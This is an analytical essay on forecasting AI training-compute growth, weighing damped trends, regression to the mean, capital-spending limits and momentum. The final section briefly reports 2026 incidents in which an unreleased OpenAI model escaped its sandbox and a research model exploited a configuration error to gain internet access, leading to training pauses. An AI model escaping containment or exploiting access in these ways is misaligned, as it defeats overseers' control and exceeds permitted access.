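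Epoch AI's simulation also departs from a constant φ. A constant φ treats a break as equally likely every year, so the expected growth rate falls by the same proportion each year from the start. In Epoch AI's formula, growth slows very little at first and then faster as the reversion date approaches. For a trend known to have room for a few more years of growth, this fits better than a fixed yearly risk.

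### How uncertain a damped forecast is

Lowering a forecast from 3,125x to 377x allows for a break but doesn't show how uncertain the outcome is. A reader who sees only the lower number may take it for a prediction of moderate growth, which is unlikely in the example.

The usual prediction intervals can make this worse because damping narrows them. An error in today's trend estimate affects every later forecast. Suppose each forecast error changes the estimated level by half the error and the estimated trend by a fifth of it. Without damping, an error of 1 changes the forecast j periods ahead by 0.5 + 0.2j, which keeps growing as j increases. With damping, the change is 0.5 + 0.2 × (φ + … + φ^j), which levels off.

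To obtain the variance of the forecast error h periods ahead, one squares these effects for j from 1 to h − 1, adds them up, adds 1, and multiplies by the one-period variance. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details*, a manual for statistical software, gives this formula for the undamped case. With the weights above and φ = 0.9, the standard deviations compare as follows:

| Periods ahead | Undamped (multiples of one-period error) | Damped (multiples of one-period error) |
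|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.8 |

The damped interval is thus 8% narrower at five periods and 21% narrower at ten. A forecaster who switches to the standard damped model as a precaution gets a forecast that is lower but also looks more certain.

The random-coefficient model gives the same central forecast but much wider intervals. McKenzie and Gardner attribute the extra width to the chance of a sudden break, and suggest that omitting this chance may partly explain why published intervals have often performed poorly. In the 5x example, even without ordinary noise, uncertainty about the break date gives the five-year outcome a standard deviation of about 1.8 years of growth, or a factor of 19 in compute.

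The uncertainty is also larger on the downside. In Epoch AI's simulation, the median projection for the largest training run in 2030 is 10^28.7 FLOP, with a range from 10^26.7 to 10^29.5. The lower end is a factor of about 90 below the median, and the upper end is a factor of about six above it. A forecaster who expects a break could therefore publish the straight-line path with yearly probabilities of a break, and readers could use these to work out the median, the mean or the damped trend.

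### Fitted and imported damping factors

Gardner recommends fitting φ to each series. A strong trend with little noise gives a φ near 1, which makes the forecast nearly a straight line. If φ is below about 0.5, he would use simple smoothing and forecast no trend. He accepts that damped forecasts may be too low for strongly trending series.

By this advice, a forecaster needs a separate argument for applying an average φ from business data to training compute. Values of φ from business data can be very low. Gardner reports that in about half of the M3 series where the fit produced damping, the forecasts had practically no trend left. This is partly because the estimated slopes are noisy, which is a much smaller problem for the full record of training compute.

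Fitting φ also has a weakness when the concern is a future break. If φ is the yearly chance that a trend survives, the probability of n unbroken years is φ^n, which is highest at φ = 1. Fitting φ only to the survival record of a trend that has never broken will therefore always suggest no damping, even if the trend is about to break.

The fast growth in training compute has lasted roughly fifteen years. A trend with φ = 0.9 would have a 21% chance of lasting that long, and one with φ = 0.8 only a 3.5% chance, so the record is fairly strong evidence against φ = 0.8 but weak evidence against 0.9. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of φ as equally likely, gives an estimate of 16/17, or 0.94. That value raises the five-year damped forecast to a little over 800x, about twice the forecast at φ = 0.9. Even 0.94 may be too high, because forecasters take an interest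 in training compute partly for its long record of growth.

These calculations are much less informative for METR's recent trend and the ECI's current one, which are both only about two years old. Armstrong and colleagues advise damping the trend toward zero, or averaging it with those of similar series, whenever the forecast period is longer than the available history. Gardner considers that rule too cautious. He regularly makes long-range forecasts of how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem. Because of mergers and changes in redemption policy, the relevant history is often shorter than the period he has to forecast, but he still has strong reasons to expect growth throughout that period.

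## The case that fast growth falls back

Two arguments suggest that a break in a fast trend will usually lower growth. First, a trend that attracts attention for its speed probably owes part of that speed to luck, which won't last. Second, AI takes a larger share of firms' cash and of world output every year, and neither share can grow forever.

The statistical and economic arguments for a slowdown lead to different forecasts, although people often treat them as one. The statistical argument requires no knowledge of what drives a series, and it lowers the forecast from the first year. The economic argument depends on budgets and construction times, so growth could continue at full speed until one of them becomes a limit.

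### Luck and the growth of nations

Suppose a growth rate has a lasting part and a temporary part. The fastest series in any group will tend to be those whose temporary part happened to be large. In the next period they will usually still grow faster than average, but by less. This is regression to the mean, and a simple forecast that allows for it is:

forecast growth = average growth + b × (recent growth − average growth)

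This is the straight-line forecast if b is 1. If b is 0, recent growth doesn't help predict future growth, and the forecast is the group average.

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) estimated b for national economies by comparing growth in output per person across decades. The earliest data covered 66 countries and the later data covered 142. From one decade to the next, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36 and b was between 0.21 and 0.38. Growth in one decade accounted for at most 13% of the variation in the next. With two decades in between, the correlation was 0.15 in one comparison and −0.02 in the other.

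China's output per person grew 9.7% a year in the 2000s. A regression that also accounted for income levels predicted growth of 5.0% a year for 2013–2023 and 3.3% for the decade after. At those rates, China's economy would reach $21 trillion in 2033, compared with $60 trillion if its growth continued unchanged. Pritchett and Summers were much more confident that growth would slow than about why or when.

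The slowdowns in their data were often sudden. They list 28 episodes of growth above 6% a year, with a median length of nine years, though their dating method excluded any shorter than eight years. Twenty-one of the episodes had ended, 19 of them in slower growth. Median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year, close to the world average. Faster growth also raised the risk of a slowdown, which for a country with China's income was an estimated 4.5% at average growth and 14.4% at China's growth rate. If φ is the chance that a trend survives another year, these estimates are a reason to set φ lower for faster trends.

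Suppose, for example, that b is 0.3 for training compute and that growth falls back toward the 1.5x a year seen before 2010. Calculated in logs, growth would slow from 5x a year to an average of 2.2x over the next ten years. Compute would grow about 2,100 times in total, compared with 9.8 million times on the straight line. Pritchett and Summers found that booms persisted more than slumps, with an average b of 0.44 for countries growing faster than the mean. With that value, compute would grow 2.5x a year, or about 11,500 times in total. Over ten years, b = 0.3 keeps three years' worth of the excess growth. A damped trend with φ = 0.76 would keep about the same amount if it faded toward 1.5x a year instead of toward zero growth.

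The calculation takes b from countries and the average from compute's own past, and neither choice has much support. Countries provide 142 comparable cases, but there is no similar group of technologies for estimating a normal growth rate for compute. It is also hard to attribute much of compute's growth to luck, because the rate has lasted for about fifteen years. Growth in the 2010s would have predicted growth since 2020 very well.

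Luck is a more serious concern for METR's time horizon. The trend since 2024, about 17x a year, is the fastest of the three that METR reports and is based on the shortest record. A forecaster who chooses it because it is fast also selects for temporary factors that raised it. If half of its excess over the full-record trend of 3.6x, measured on a log scale, is temporary, the better estimate is about 7.8x, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

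Selection also affects which technologies attract forecasts. Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* (1989) reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, only about 20% of those forecasts proved accurate. Gardner quotes Schnaars's advice to cut or damp any trend estimate, and to be "especially suspicious of forecasts that are based on accelerating trends in growth". Schnaars made an exception for computers, the only industry in which he found that very optimistic forecasts had consistently come true. He attributed this to steady change in one direction, with prices falling, performance improving and the market expanding.

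Also, many of the forecasts he counted as failures, such as those for video calling, were early rather than wrong. A damped forecast would have done better in the 1970s, but one with a low ceiling would eventually have failed too.

### Spending as a share of cash and output

The economic argument that fast growth falls back doesn't depend on luck. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the firms' own guidance at $720–740 billion as of late October. AI accounts for most of the increase, though some of the spending goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

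The table projects $725 billion forward at 77% annual growth and compares the results with current annual output, taken as roughly $30 trillion for the United States and $120 trillion for the world.

| Year | Spending ($ trillion) | Share of current US output (%) | Share of current world output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.73 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2027 | 1.28 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 2.27 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
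| 2029 | 4.02 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 2030 | 7.12 | 24 | 5.9 |

At the same growth rate, four companies' spending would pass $120 trillion, current world output, by 2035. A straight-line forecast of spending therefore has to fail within about a decade. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024) made a similar calculation for the cost of training a single model. Growth of about 2.5x a year would bring that cost to $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which he considered implausible.

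This arithmetic gives only a rough date for the slowdown. The four firms would reach a spending limit of 5% of current world output around 2030, and a limit of 10% about 15 months later. AI could also raise the limit by making the economy grow faster. Martens estimated that productivity in advanced economies would have to grow 3% a year for the trend in model costs to continue to 2030.

The firms will run out of their own cash much sooner. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, the five doubled their capital spending to $556.9 billion. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, rose 29% to $542.9 billion, so spending exceeded cash flow for the first time since 2011.

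On these figures, capital spending rose from about 66% of the firms' operating cash flow to 103% in a year. Spending doubled because cash flow grew 1.29-fold and the share of it that the firms spent grew 1.56-fold. Cash flow could keep rising as long as their businesses grow, but the firms can keep raising the share they spend only with outside money.

The firms are raising that money. The five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and Meta is considering $95 billion. Investors have started to object. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together lost $900 billion in market value the day after their third-quarter results, though all four remain highly profitable.

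Analysts expect slower growth in 2027. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts that capital spending by nine large cloud providers will rise 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 38%. Compute can grow faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year.

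### Lead times and the length of training runs

Larger projects take longer to build, even with unlimited money. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that this will slow the growth of compute because investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. Investors might finance a thousandfold increase in three tenfold steps, with each step taking longer than the one before.

A developer can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A very large data centre or power plant, at $10–30 billion, takes two to three years. Investment of around $300 billion requires a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Across this range, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time.

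Epoch AI applied the estimate to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion of compute and was expanding it 2.2x a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

The size of this delay depends on how the extra time adds up. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would drop to a steady 1.8x a year and the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2032. This amounts to reducing the slope of the trend. Epoch AI reaches 2035 by letting the delays accumulate, so growth keeps slowing as the projects get larger, which resembles a damped trend.

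Epoch AI allows that lead times might lengthen by much less than a year per tenfold increase. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. The forecast also applies to a developer's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share. The slowdown hasn't appeared in OpenAI's compute spending so far. The 2.2x came from the rise in that spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and Epoch AI's more recent figure is 3x a year. There are small signs of delay elsewhere. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

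Run length will stop contributing to growth sooner. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The nine-month limit on useful runs reflects the cost of starting early, with older chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, or about 4.05x together. A run of L years is then worth

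L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest at L = 1/ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress in algorithms would lower the limit, because developers would gain more by waiting. Once runs reach the limit, developers could still make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster, but that would require more money and construction.

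### What slower compute growth would do to capability

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Much of recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. This training started small, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Ord estimated they could raise it about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. From then on, it can grow only as fast as total compute.

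Ord also gives a reason why capability depends so heavily on continued growth in compute. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That increase takes 8.6 years if compute grows 5x a year, and 17 years if it grows 2.2x a year, which is half the growth rate on a log scale. But past progress happened under the same relationship, so the relationship isn't by itself a reason to expect slower progress while compute keeps growing at the same rate.

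It is too early to test Ord's forecast, and the steady rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index up to September 2026 fits his expectation of little slowing this year. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* objects that developers have twice found a new way to scale when an old one was running out, and may do so again.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay growth in METR's time horizon. Their model assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. To estimate the relationship, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used nearly the same algorithms throughout. The horizon rose roughly as effective compute to the power 0.454, so ten times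 the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. Whitfill and colleagues adopt a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If efficiency grows faster than λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, the denominator outgrows the numerator and efficiency growth slows. Efficiency growth speeds up when it is below that rate, so it eventually settles there. One estimate for OpenAI is that λ/β is about 0.95.

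If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, measured in logs, the two effects combine:

growth rate of the time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × g ≈ 0.89 × g

The growth rate of the time horizon is thus proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2.2x a year, roughly halving its exponential rate, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double about every 14 months.

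Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the ratio between the two growth rates in OpenAI's own record from 2018 to 2025, not on the 0.89. They used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the technology publication The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. The resulting compute path stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, it continues at the growth rate of 2029–2030, so this forecast too has a lower constant slope and no ceiling.

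On this path, AI systems reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because a larger part of the remaining growth comes after the slowdown.

The delays could be longer still. A straight line on log scales fit both model families well, but the trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. They consider the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

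METR's newer data also cast doubt on the proportional rule, which relies on the horizon and training compute each having grown at a constant rate. Otherwise, the ratio between their growth rates need not have been constant. The horizon has been doubling more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole record, and training compute did not accelerate to match. The old ratio may return if reinforcement learning produced a one-off surge, but the model overstates the delays if algorithms now improve without a matching increase in compute.

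The model also excludes a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms, the better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers, and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. It treats experimental compute as the only input to research, so adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues accept that this assumption is contestable and that their forecast would hold only until such a loop began.

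An appendix to their paper tests this assumption by adding researchers as a second input. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could increase total research labour much faster than hiring does. The appendix estimates that research labour would have to grow about 8.4x a year to cancel out a fall in compute growth from 5x to 2.2x.

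### The rate that growth falls to

Regression to the mean brings growth back to an average rate, but the economic limits apply only to spending and the length of training runs. If spending and run length both stopped growing, compute would still grow at the rate price-performance improves, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.35x a year.

Capital spending would probably keep growing even if the firms held it to a fixed share of cash flow, because it would rise with cash flow. If cash flow kept growing 29% a year, which is very fast for a business, compute could grow about 1.74x a year. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a similar range. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, which would cut growth from 5x a year to roughly 1.5–1.7x.

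The table assumes that compute grows 5x a year for two more years and then drops to a lower rate at once.

| Growth after the second year | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25x | 25x |
| Price-performance alone (1.35x a year) | 62x | 276x |
| Rate before 2010 (1.5x) | 84x | 641x |
| Price-performance and cash flow (1.74x) | 132x | 2,100x |
| No slowdown (5x) | 3,125x | 9.8 million x |

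Five years ahead, the timing of the slowdown matters about as much as the growth rate that follows it. One more year at 5x before a drop to 1.5x would multiply the total by 3.3, and the total in the 1.5x row is 3.4 times the total in the zero-growth row. Ten years ahead, the later growth rate matters more, because the 1.5x total is 26 times the zero-growth total, while an extra year of fast growth still multiplies the total by only 3.3.

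Growth could also fall below its long-run rate for a time. If operating cash flow at the five companies in the Reuters analysis rose another 29%, but they went back to putting 66% of it into capital spending, that spending would drop by 17%.

For capability, much depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* assumes they do. It combines 3x a year from algorithms with 1.4x from hardware, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would slow too, because growth in the compute used for experiments would slow. Hardware growth of 1.4x a year would produce algorithmic gains of only about 1.4x, and effective compute would grow 1.9x a year. On their model-family estimates, the time horizon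 would double about every 13 months if algorithmic progress held up and every 28 months if it slowed.

### Slowdowns that came late or not yet

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, forecast a slowdown in the growth of training compute, but training compute kept growing. Forecasts of spending have also been too low. In January 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a little over $640 billion that year, and by October their plans were about 14% higher. TrendForce raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. Firms have also signed long-term commitments to buy future capacity, which make a sudden stop less likely in the next year or two.

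Even among national economies, China is an exception to the pattern of fast growth falling back. It had already sustained growth above 6% a year for longer than any other country in Pritchett and Summers's data, and its growth had accelerated partway through. A forecast made in 1990 that assumed China would follow the average experience would have been far too low for two decades.

These cases are a reason to expect any slowdown to come later than the first warnings suggest, and to distrust forecasts of one in the coming year. They are weaker evidence about whether a slowdown will come at all, because a share of resources still has a limit even if many early warnings were wrong. The firms also have less room to increase spending than they did when people made the earlier predictions. Over the year to September 2026, the combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of Amazon,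 Google, Meta and Microsoft was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. In the latest quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

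## The case for momentum

Advocates of conservative forecasting don't always recommend damping. *Golden rule of forecasting* defines a conservative forecast as one that fits everything known about the situation, even if it predicts more change. Armstrong and colleagues started from the idea that a conservative forecast predicts less change, but found that this led to contradictions. Suppose a poor country has just removed large barriers to trade and investment. A forecaster who knows this and still lowers the growth forecast is ignoring relevant evidence.

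By that definition, damping is a mistake if it takes the forecast far from a consistent long-term trend with well-supported and lasting causes. Their example is Moore's law, which had held for more than half a century when they wrote. A forecast that it would weaken needed strong evidence that its causes had changed. They make a similar exception when a new cause, such as a large tax cut or a much better product, should strengthen a trend.

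If the exemption covers AI compute, forecasters who want to damp the trend must justify doing so. But the exemption has weaker support than the advice to damp unstable series. Armstrong and colleagues found eight papers that measured the gain from damping such series, while for the exemption they offer an argument and the example of Moore's law.

### Causal forces and contrary trends

Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, had proposed a way to use knowledge of causes in a forecast. Someone familiar with a series judges the net effect of everything likely to influence its trend, and assigns the series to a class:

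| Causal force | Effect on the series | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Pushes it up, whatever the recent trend | Unit sales |
| Decay | Pushes it down, whatever the recent trend | Production costs |
| Supporting | Reinforces the recent trend, up or down | Possibly property prices |
| Opposing | Works against the recent trend | Staff loss rates |
| Regressing | Pulls it toward an average | Batting averages |
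| Unknown | Unclear | Exchange rates |

In a growth series, where the underlying causes push the values up, Armstrong and Collopy extend an upward trend without damping. A downward trend in the same series is contrary to those causes, so they damp it heavily or drop it. Holt's method extends both trends, which amounts to assuming that the forces on every series support its current trend.

Armstrong and Collopy tested the rule on 20 contrary yearly series from the first M-competition. Replacing Holt's method with a no-change forecast reduced the median error from 8.3% to 6.8% one year ahead and from 19.9% to 11.9% six years ahead, a 40% reduction at the longer range. Dropping contrary trends also helped in four other data sets, where the long-range reduction averaged 43%. But the result for the original 20 series depends on the error measure. When they divided each Holt error by the no-change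 error and averaged the ratios, Holt's method was 10% better at six years.

AI compute is rising, so the 84 series whose trends agreed with their causes are more relevant. On the same ratio measure, Holt's six-year error was less than half that of the no-change forecast. Trends of this kind are worth extending, but the test only compared a full trend with no trend, so it doesn't show whether a damped trend would have done even better.

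Being a growth series can't be enough to exempt a series from damping, because growth series are too common. Armstrong and Collopy could clearly identify the causal forces for 79 series, and 92% of those were growth series. The 79 series came from the same competition in which damping reduced average errors, although damping made little difference in Gardner and McKenzie's small sample of yearly data.

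### Which class AI compute belongs to

*Rule-Based Forecasting* (Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, 2001) puts unit sales of computers in the growth class because of rising incomes, better products and falling prices. Training compute seems to belong there too. But the class gives only the direction of a trend, so growth of 1.5x a year fits it as well as growth of 5x.

Training compute depends on price-performance, run length and spending, which have different causes. Price-performance has improved steadily for reasons much like those behind Moore's law. Growth forces also lengthen training runs, until the runs reach their economic limit. Spending is harder to classify. Rising revenue and share prices attract capital and falling ones drive it away, so the forces on spending appear to be supporting, meaning they reinforce the current trend. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy had found no supporting series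 among the hundreds they had examined. If AI investment is one, it is unusual, and its momentum could carry it down as well as up.

Forecasting the terms separately may help. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split series with conflicting causes into parts and forecast each part. Errors fell by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for splitting, and hardly changed for the other three. Splitting a series makes sense only if the parts are at least as easy to forecast as the whole, which may not be true of training compute. Records of total training compute go back about fifteen years, but Epoch AI's breakdown starts in 2018. Errors in the parts also multiply, so if the forecasts for spending and price-performance are both 20% too high, the forecast for compute is 44% too high.

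Knowing the causes of a trend doesn't remove the need to damp it at long range. *Rule-Based Forecasting* recommends reducing the trend as the horizon lengthens, because uncertainty grows. Gardner also doubts that forecasters can detect changes in causal forces as they happen. With AI, they would have to distinguish a lasting change of mind among investors from a bad week on the stock market.

### Spending commitments

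Firms have already committed large sums to future spending. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald, and another $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to begin. Meta will start leasing data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029, at sites expected to cost $41 billion. Microsoft has a contract worth almost $20 billion with Nebius, which rents out computing capacity. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) that the contract runs into the 2030s.

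Commitments like these are better evidence that spending will stay at its current level than that it will keep growing at the same rate. Alphabet's $924 billion in commitments would cover about 4.6 years of capital spending at its 2026 rate of roughly $200 billion a year, but only about two and a quarter years if spending grew by half every year. Both estimates are too high, because some of the commitments are for energy and inventory.

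Firms' announced plans have been a fairly good guide to spending in 2026, and their main error was being too low. In January, Alphabet expected to spend $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. By October, Alphabet had raised its range to $195–205 billion and Meta to $135–145 billion, while Amazon had gone from $200 billion to $220 billion. Quarterly forecasts could also be too high. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast, because of the supplier delays behind its October cut. Some of the delayed capacity will arrive in the first half of 2027. One year during a boom is weak evidence of how well such plans hold in a downturn.

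Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but these plans don't imply that spending will grow as fast as it did in 2026. Fitzgerald's estimate for the four largest spenders implies growth of 38% in 2027, which on a log scale is 0.56 of the 77% growth in 2026. If the estimate turns out 14% too low, as the January plans for 2026 did, the ratio is about 0.8. One year-to-year comparison can't establish a damping factor, but the near-term evidence that spending has momentum is also evidence that its growth is slowing.

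Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Its data centre capacity should exceed 10 gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2028, seven of which have yet to be added. Capacity can therefore keep rising for a time after a company starts planning to spend less.

How quickly the firms could stop spending also depends on what they buy. About 75% of Microsoft's latest quarterly spending went on shorter-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. A firm can usually cancel next year's chip purchases more easily than abandon a half-finished building. But a finished building earns nothing without chips, so firms with construction under way are under pressure to keep buying them.

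### Rivalry and revenue

Competition can keep a firm spending when it would rather wait. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient but wasn't possible in the world as it is. New competitors also add to total investment. SpaceX planned to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites a Financial Times report. Adding SpaceX to Fitzgerald's four firms raises expected investment growth for 2027 from 38% to about 57%.

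The same rivalry makes firms' decisions less independent. If each firm spends partly because the others do, a cut by one gives the others less reason to spend, and a slowdown could spread quickly. SpaceX's increase is also only planned, and it would more than triple the company's spending in a year.

Revenue gives spending a firmer basis. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon thinks that its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The third-quarter figures show how far this growth kept up with investment:

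| Company | Growth in cloud revenue over a year | Growth in capital spending over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | 48% | About 30% |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | More than 100% | 114% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 39% | 102% (AWS only) |

Microsoft's cloud revenue grew faster than its investment, while Amazon's spending grew much faster than the revenue it is supposed to produce. Revenue normally lags investment because new data centres earn money over several years, but Amazon needs either much faster revenue growth later or more outside money to keep increasing its spending at this rate.

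A simple model shows when revenue can sustain exponential growth. Suppose each dollar spent on compute brings in k dollars of revenue the following year, and the developer spends a share s of that revenue on more compute:

next year's spending = s × k × this year's spending

If k is 4 and s is 0.75, spending triples every year. This growth is a straight line on a log scale for as long as s and k stay constant. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a similar reason for expecting exponential trends, which is that they arise when growth is proportional to the current value.

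Now suppose that the best uses of AI come first, so that k falls by 10% a year. Growth drops from 3x in the first year to 2.7x in the second and 2.4x in the third. After five years, spending is 85 times its starting value, compared with 243 times on the straight line. Spending peaks after eleven years. The log growth rate falls by the same amount each year, rather than by the same proportion as in a damped trend, so growth slows gently at first but spending eventually declines. How long the momentum from reinvestment lasts depends on the return to each additional dollar.

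### The argument of *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI's case for continued growth in training compute starts with how long and steadily it has grown. Extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. Even a major algorithmic advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, didn't disrupt the trend. Epoch AI therefore takes the trend as its baseline and looks for anything that would stop it before 2030.

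It considers five possible bottlenecks:

- **Power.** The largest runs already used more than 100 megawatts and would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than almost any power station generates. Developers could spread a run across several sites and add solar, batteries or off-grid gas.
- **Data.** Developers could use up the stock of public human-written text before 2027. They could turn to images, video and text that models generate themselves.
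- **Chips.** Larger clusters were already under construction, and theoretical limits leave room for chips to improve at least another 50-fold.
- **Latency.** The successive steps of a training run take a minimum amount of time, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this to be a clear obstacle by 2030.
- **Investment.** The hardware for the largest run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US output. Developers' revenue had been growing about 3x a year, faster than the 2.5x growth in the cost of training a frontier model.

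Revenue growth can't slow much before training costs grow faster than revenue. If revenue growth fell to 2x a year while training costs kept growing 2.5x, the cost of a frontier model would take a 25% larger share of revenue each year. Epoch AI argues that investors might accept this if they expect AI to automate a large part of the economy. In one of its estimates, doubling output on half of all remote work tasks would raise GDP by 7–10%.

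Evidence that growth can overcome each obstacle doesn't show that it probably will. If each of the five had an independent 90% chance of causing no delay, the chance of avoiding any delay would be 59%. The real risks are linked, because money helps with power, data and chips. This link raises the chance that none of the five causes a delay, but it also means that a loss of funding would make several obstacles harder to overcome at once.

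Epoch AI names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. A recession, a war or a stall in capabilities could also cause one. If capabilities stalled, developers might stop paying for larger training runs and concentrate on serving existing models cheaply. Epoch AI's evidence from spending plans reaches only to 2028. For the last two years of the forecast, it relies on revenue still growing and investors still believing in the returns.

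### Changes of sentiment

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. This is a warning about financing, but one company could easily cut its spending while the total rises, as happened when Microsoft made a small cut in October.

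PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July. Of these, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, and none planned to cut them. But the survey preceded the third-quarter results, and customers can change their budgets faster than a data centre can be finished.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Alphabet fell almost 13% after its results, its worst trading day ever, but its earnings had missed expectations and growth in its search business had slowed to 12%. Investors may have been reacting to these results as much as to the company's spending. Slower search growth still weakens the case for momentum, because search advertising helps pay for Google's data centres. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow can cover, according to LaC News24.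 They can borrow the difference only as long as lenders are willing to lend it.

### The training pauses of 2026

A single decision can also stop a trend that depends on decisions. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

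OpenAI's second training pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1. It also barred internet access during frontier training, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports.

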